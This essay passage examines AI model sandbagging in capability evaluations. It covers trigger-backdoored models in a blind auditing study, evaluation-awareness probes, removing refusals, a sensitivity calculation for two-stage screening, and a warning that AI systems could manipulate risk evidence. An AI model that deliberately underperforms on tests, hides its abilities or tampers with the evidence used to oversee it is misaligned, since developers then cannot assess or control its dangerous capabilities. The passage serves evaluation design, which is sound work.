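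OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This finding concerns Astra's ability to sandbag, since it was following instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging. It also rates the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden tasks undetected, so the failure to find sandbagging is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be for an older model.

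### A blind search for sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of human evaluators, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, and gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages. A second team had to find the models trained to underperform without knowing how many there were.

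In the first phase, the evaluators could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they could also train the models on a few correct answers.

| | First phase | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sandbaggers caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
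| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flags had a positive predictive value of 25% in the first phase and 33% in the second, below the 40% expected from picking models at random. After the first phase, the evaluators were confident that only one model was fit for release, and it was one of the two sandbaggers.

Training gave the most useful result. A single correct example from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Examples from different tests did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The evaluators caught only one sandbagger in the second phase because the other underperformed only on the cybersecurity test, and they ran out of time to train any model on that test.

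Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a capability screen, because a developer mainly needs to know how capable the model is. If one example raises the score, the higher score is the better estimate, whether the model was sandbagging or the first test was poor.

Five models are far too few to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The exercise was harder than ordinary practice in one way, because a team had trained the models to deceive evaluators. It may have been easier in another, since a model that underperforms because of a trained-in trigger may respond better to further training than one that underperforms to pursue its own goal.

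### Parents and models as informants

A parent answering a developmental questionnaire draws on what they have seen of the child at meals, at play and with other children, so the result doesn't depend on how the child performs that day. In an AI test, the only source of information is usually the model being tested.

Parents make mistakes too. In Bradbury and colleagues' data, ordinary parents took back about two-thirds of their worrying answers in the M-CHAT-R/F interview, compared with about a quarter for parents who already had an autistic child. The reassuring answers, which the interview skips, may contain as many errors. Parents seem more reliable about specific, visible skills such as those in the ASQ-3, though the evidence comes from the test's developers.

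A parent's mistakes are at least largely separate from the child's performance in front of a specialist. A mother may misread a question about pointing, but that won't affect what the specialist sees a month later.

The staff who use an AI model every day are its nearest equivalent to a parent. They see it work on long, real tasks, often with good tools, and may notice abilities that no test covers. Records of their work could also reveal these abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by the company's models.

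Evaluators could check test scores against such records. If a model regularly finds serious software flaws for the security team but does badly on a test of that skill, either the test is flawed or the model did not make a full effort. Either problem would be a good reason to send the model to the experts.

OpenAI has tried a related method to predict misbehaviour. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The rates in Apollo's scenarios were far higher, though the two teams measured test awareness differently. Replaying real work therefore seems to make a test less obvious without fully disguising it.

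Staff are a weaker source than parents in two ways. They rarely ask a model to help with a biological weapon, so they learn more about its abilities in cybersecurity and AI research than in biology. Their employer also wants to release the model, and they may own shares in the company. Parents usually report a problem to get help for their child, but an employee who reports one may delay a product.

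### Remedies and their limits

Developers can remove a model's refusal training before testing it. OpenAI did this for its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities. The version without refusals scored slightly better than the standard version on two of three new tests and slightly worse on the third. Extra training can change a model's skills as well as its willingness to answer, so it makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score.

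*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much ability refusals hide. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying how often the model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a related test. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy complies 10% of the time, for a score of 8%. If it complies 95% of the time after its safeguards are removed, its score rises to 76%. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 68 points. This calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on real dangerous requests as on the related test, which may not be true.

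Outside testers often can't get such a version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluations of Claude Fable 5. Most evaluators used an interface that returned a refusal when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had responded. A low score could therefore reflect the safeguards or the older model.

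Removing refusals doesn't solve sandbagging, because a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A safety margin below the capability threshold, like Google DeepMind's buffer, can compensate for an error of known size. Lowering the cut-off by at least 16 points would cover the 16-point drop that OpenAI measured, but a sandbagging model could lower its score by more than that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists two responses to sandbagging: find a form of elicitation that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it tried. When the model openly refuses, counting refusals as correct answers gives such a bound. But if any wrong answer could be deliberate, the only certain upper bound is 100%, which would flag every model and make the screen useless. To set the bound below 100%, a developer needs other evidence, such as the model's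 score after training on correct answers.

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. In the blind exercise, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but they also falsely flagged models with harmless quirks.

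It isn't always clear what a probe has detected. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* interprets a successful probe as a sign that the model represents the difference between testing and real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* disputes this kind of evidence. It partly controlled for prompt format and found that probes mostly responded to the tidy layout typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form text. Such a probe might miss a model that recognises a realistic test. Probes also require access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators seldom have.

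### When both stages depend on the model's effort

Expert testing is slower and more expensive than screening, but that alone doesn't correct for sandbagging. It still depends on the model's effort, because red-teamers ask the model to attack a system and novices in a laboratory trial ask it for advice. If the model holds back in both the screen and the expert tests, both results will underestimate its ability.

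Suppose 100 dangerous models go through screening. In every test, 20 of them hide their ability and the other 80 show their full ability. Each stage detects 90% of the 80 and none of the 20, and the two stages' errors on the 80 are independent. The automated tests then flag 72 models, and the experts confirm about 65 of those.

| | If all models did their best | With 20 models that hide their ability |
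|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the automated tests | 90% | 72% |
| Sensitivity of the experts among flagged dangerous models | 90% | 90% |
| Overall sensitivity | 81% | 65% |
| Dangerous models missed by both, if every model takes both tests | 1% | 21% |

Multiplying the two sensitivities still works with the figures in the second column (72% × 90%, or about 65%). If a developer replaced the 90% with the experts' 72% sensitivity among all dangerous models, the result would be 52%, which is too low. A developer is more likely to measure both stages on models performing at their real ability, multiply 90% by 90%, and get 81%, which is too high.

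Comparing the two stages wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the experts examined all 100 models, they would find 72 dangerous ones, and the automated tests would have flagged 90% of those. The 20 hidden models would count as harmless in both sets of results. In-depth examinations of models that passed would catch ordinary misses but not the hidden models.

In this example, better tests of the same kind can't raise overall sensitivity above 80%, but evidence that doesn't depend on how hard the model tries in a test could. If logs of ordinary work exposed half of the 20 hidden models, and the developer treated those as dangerous without waiting for a high test score, overall sensitivity would rise from 65% to 75%.

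Those logs must also be independent of the model. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that developers should then consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. If a model that hides its ability also reads the logs, the developer is still relying on the same informant. OpenAI used the older GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra in some tests, which reduces the overlap between the monitor and the model being tested, although two models from one company may still share tendencies and weaknesses.
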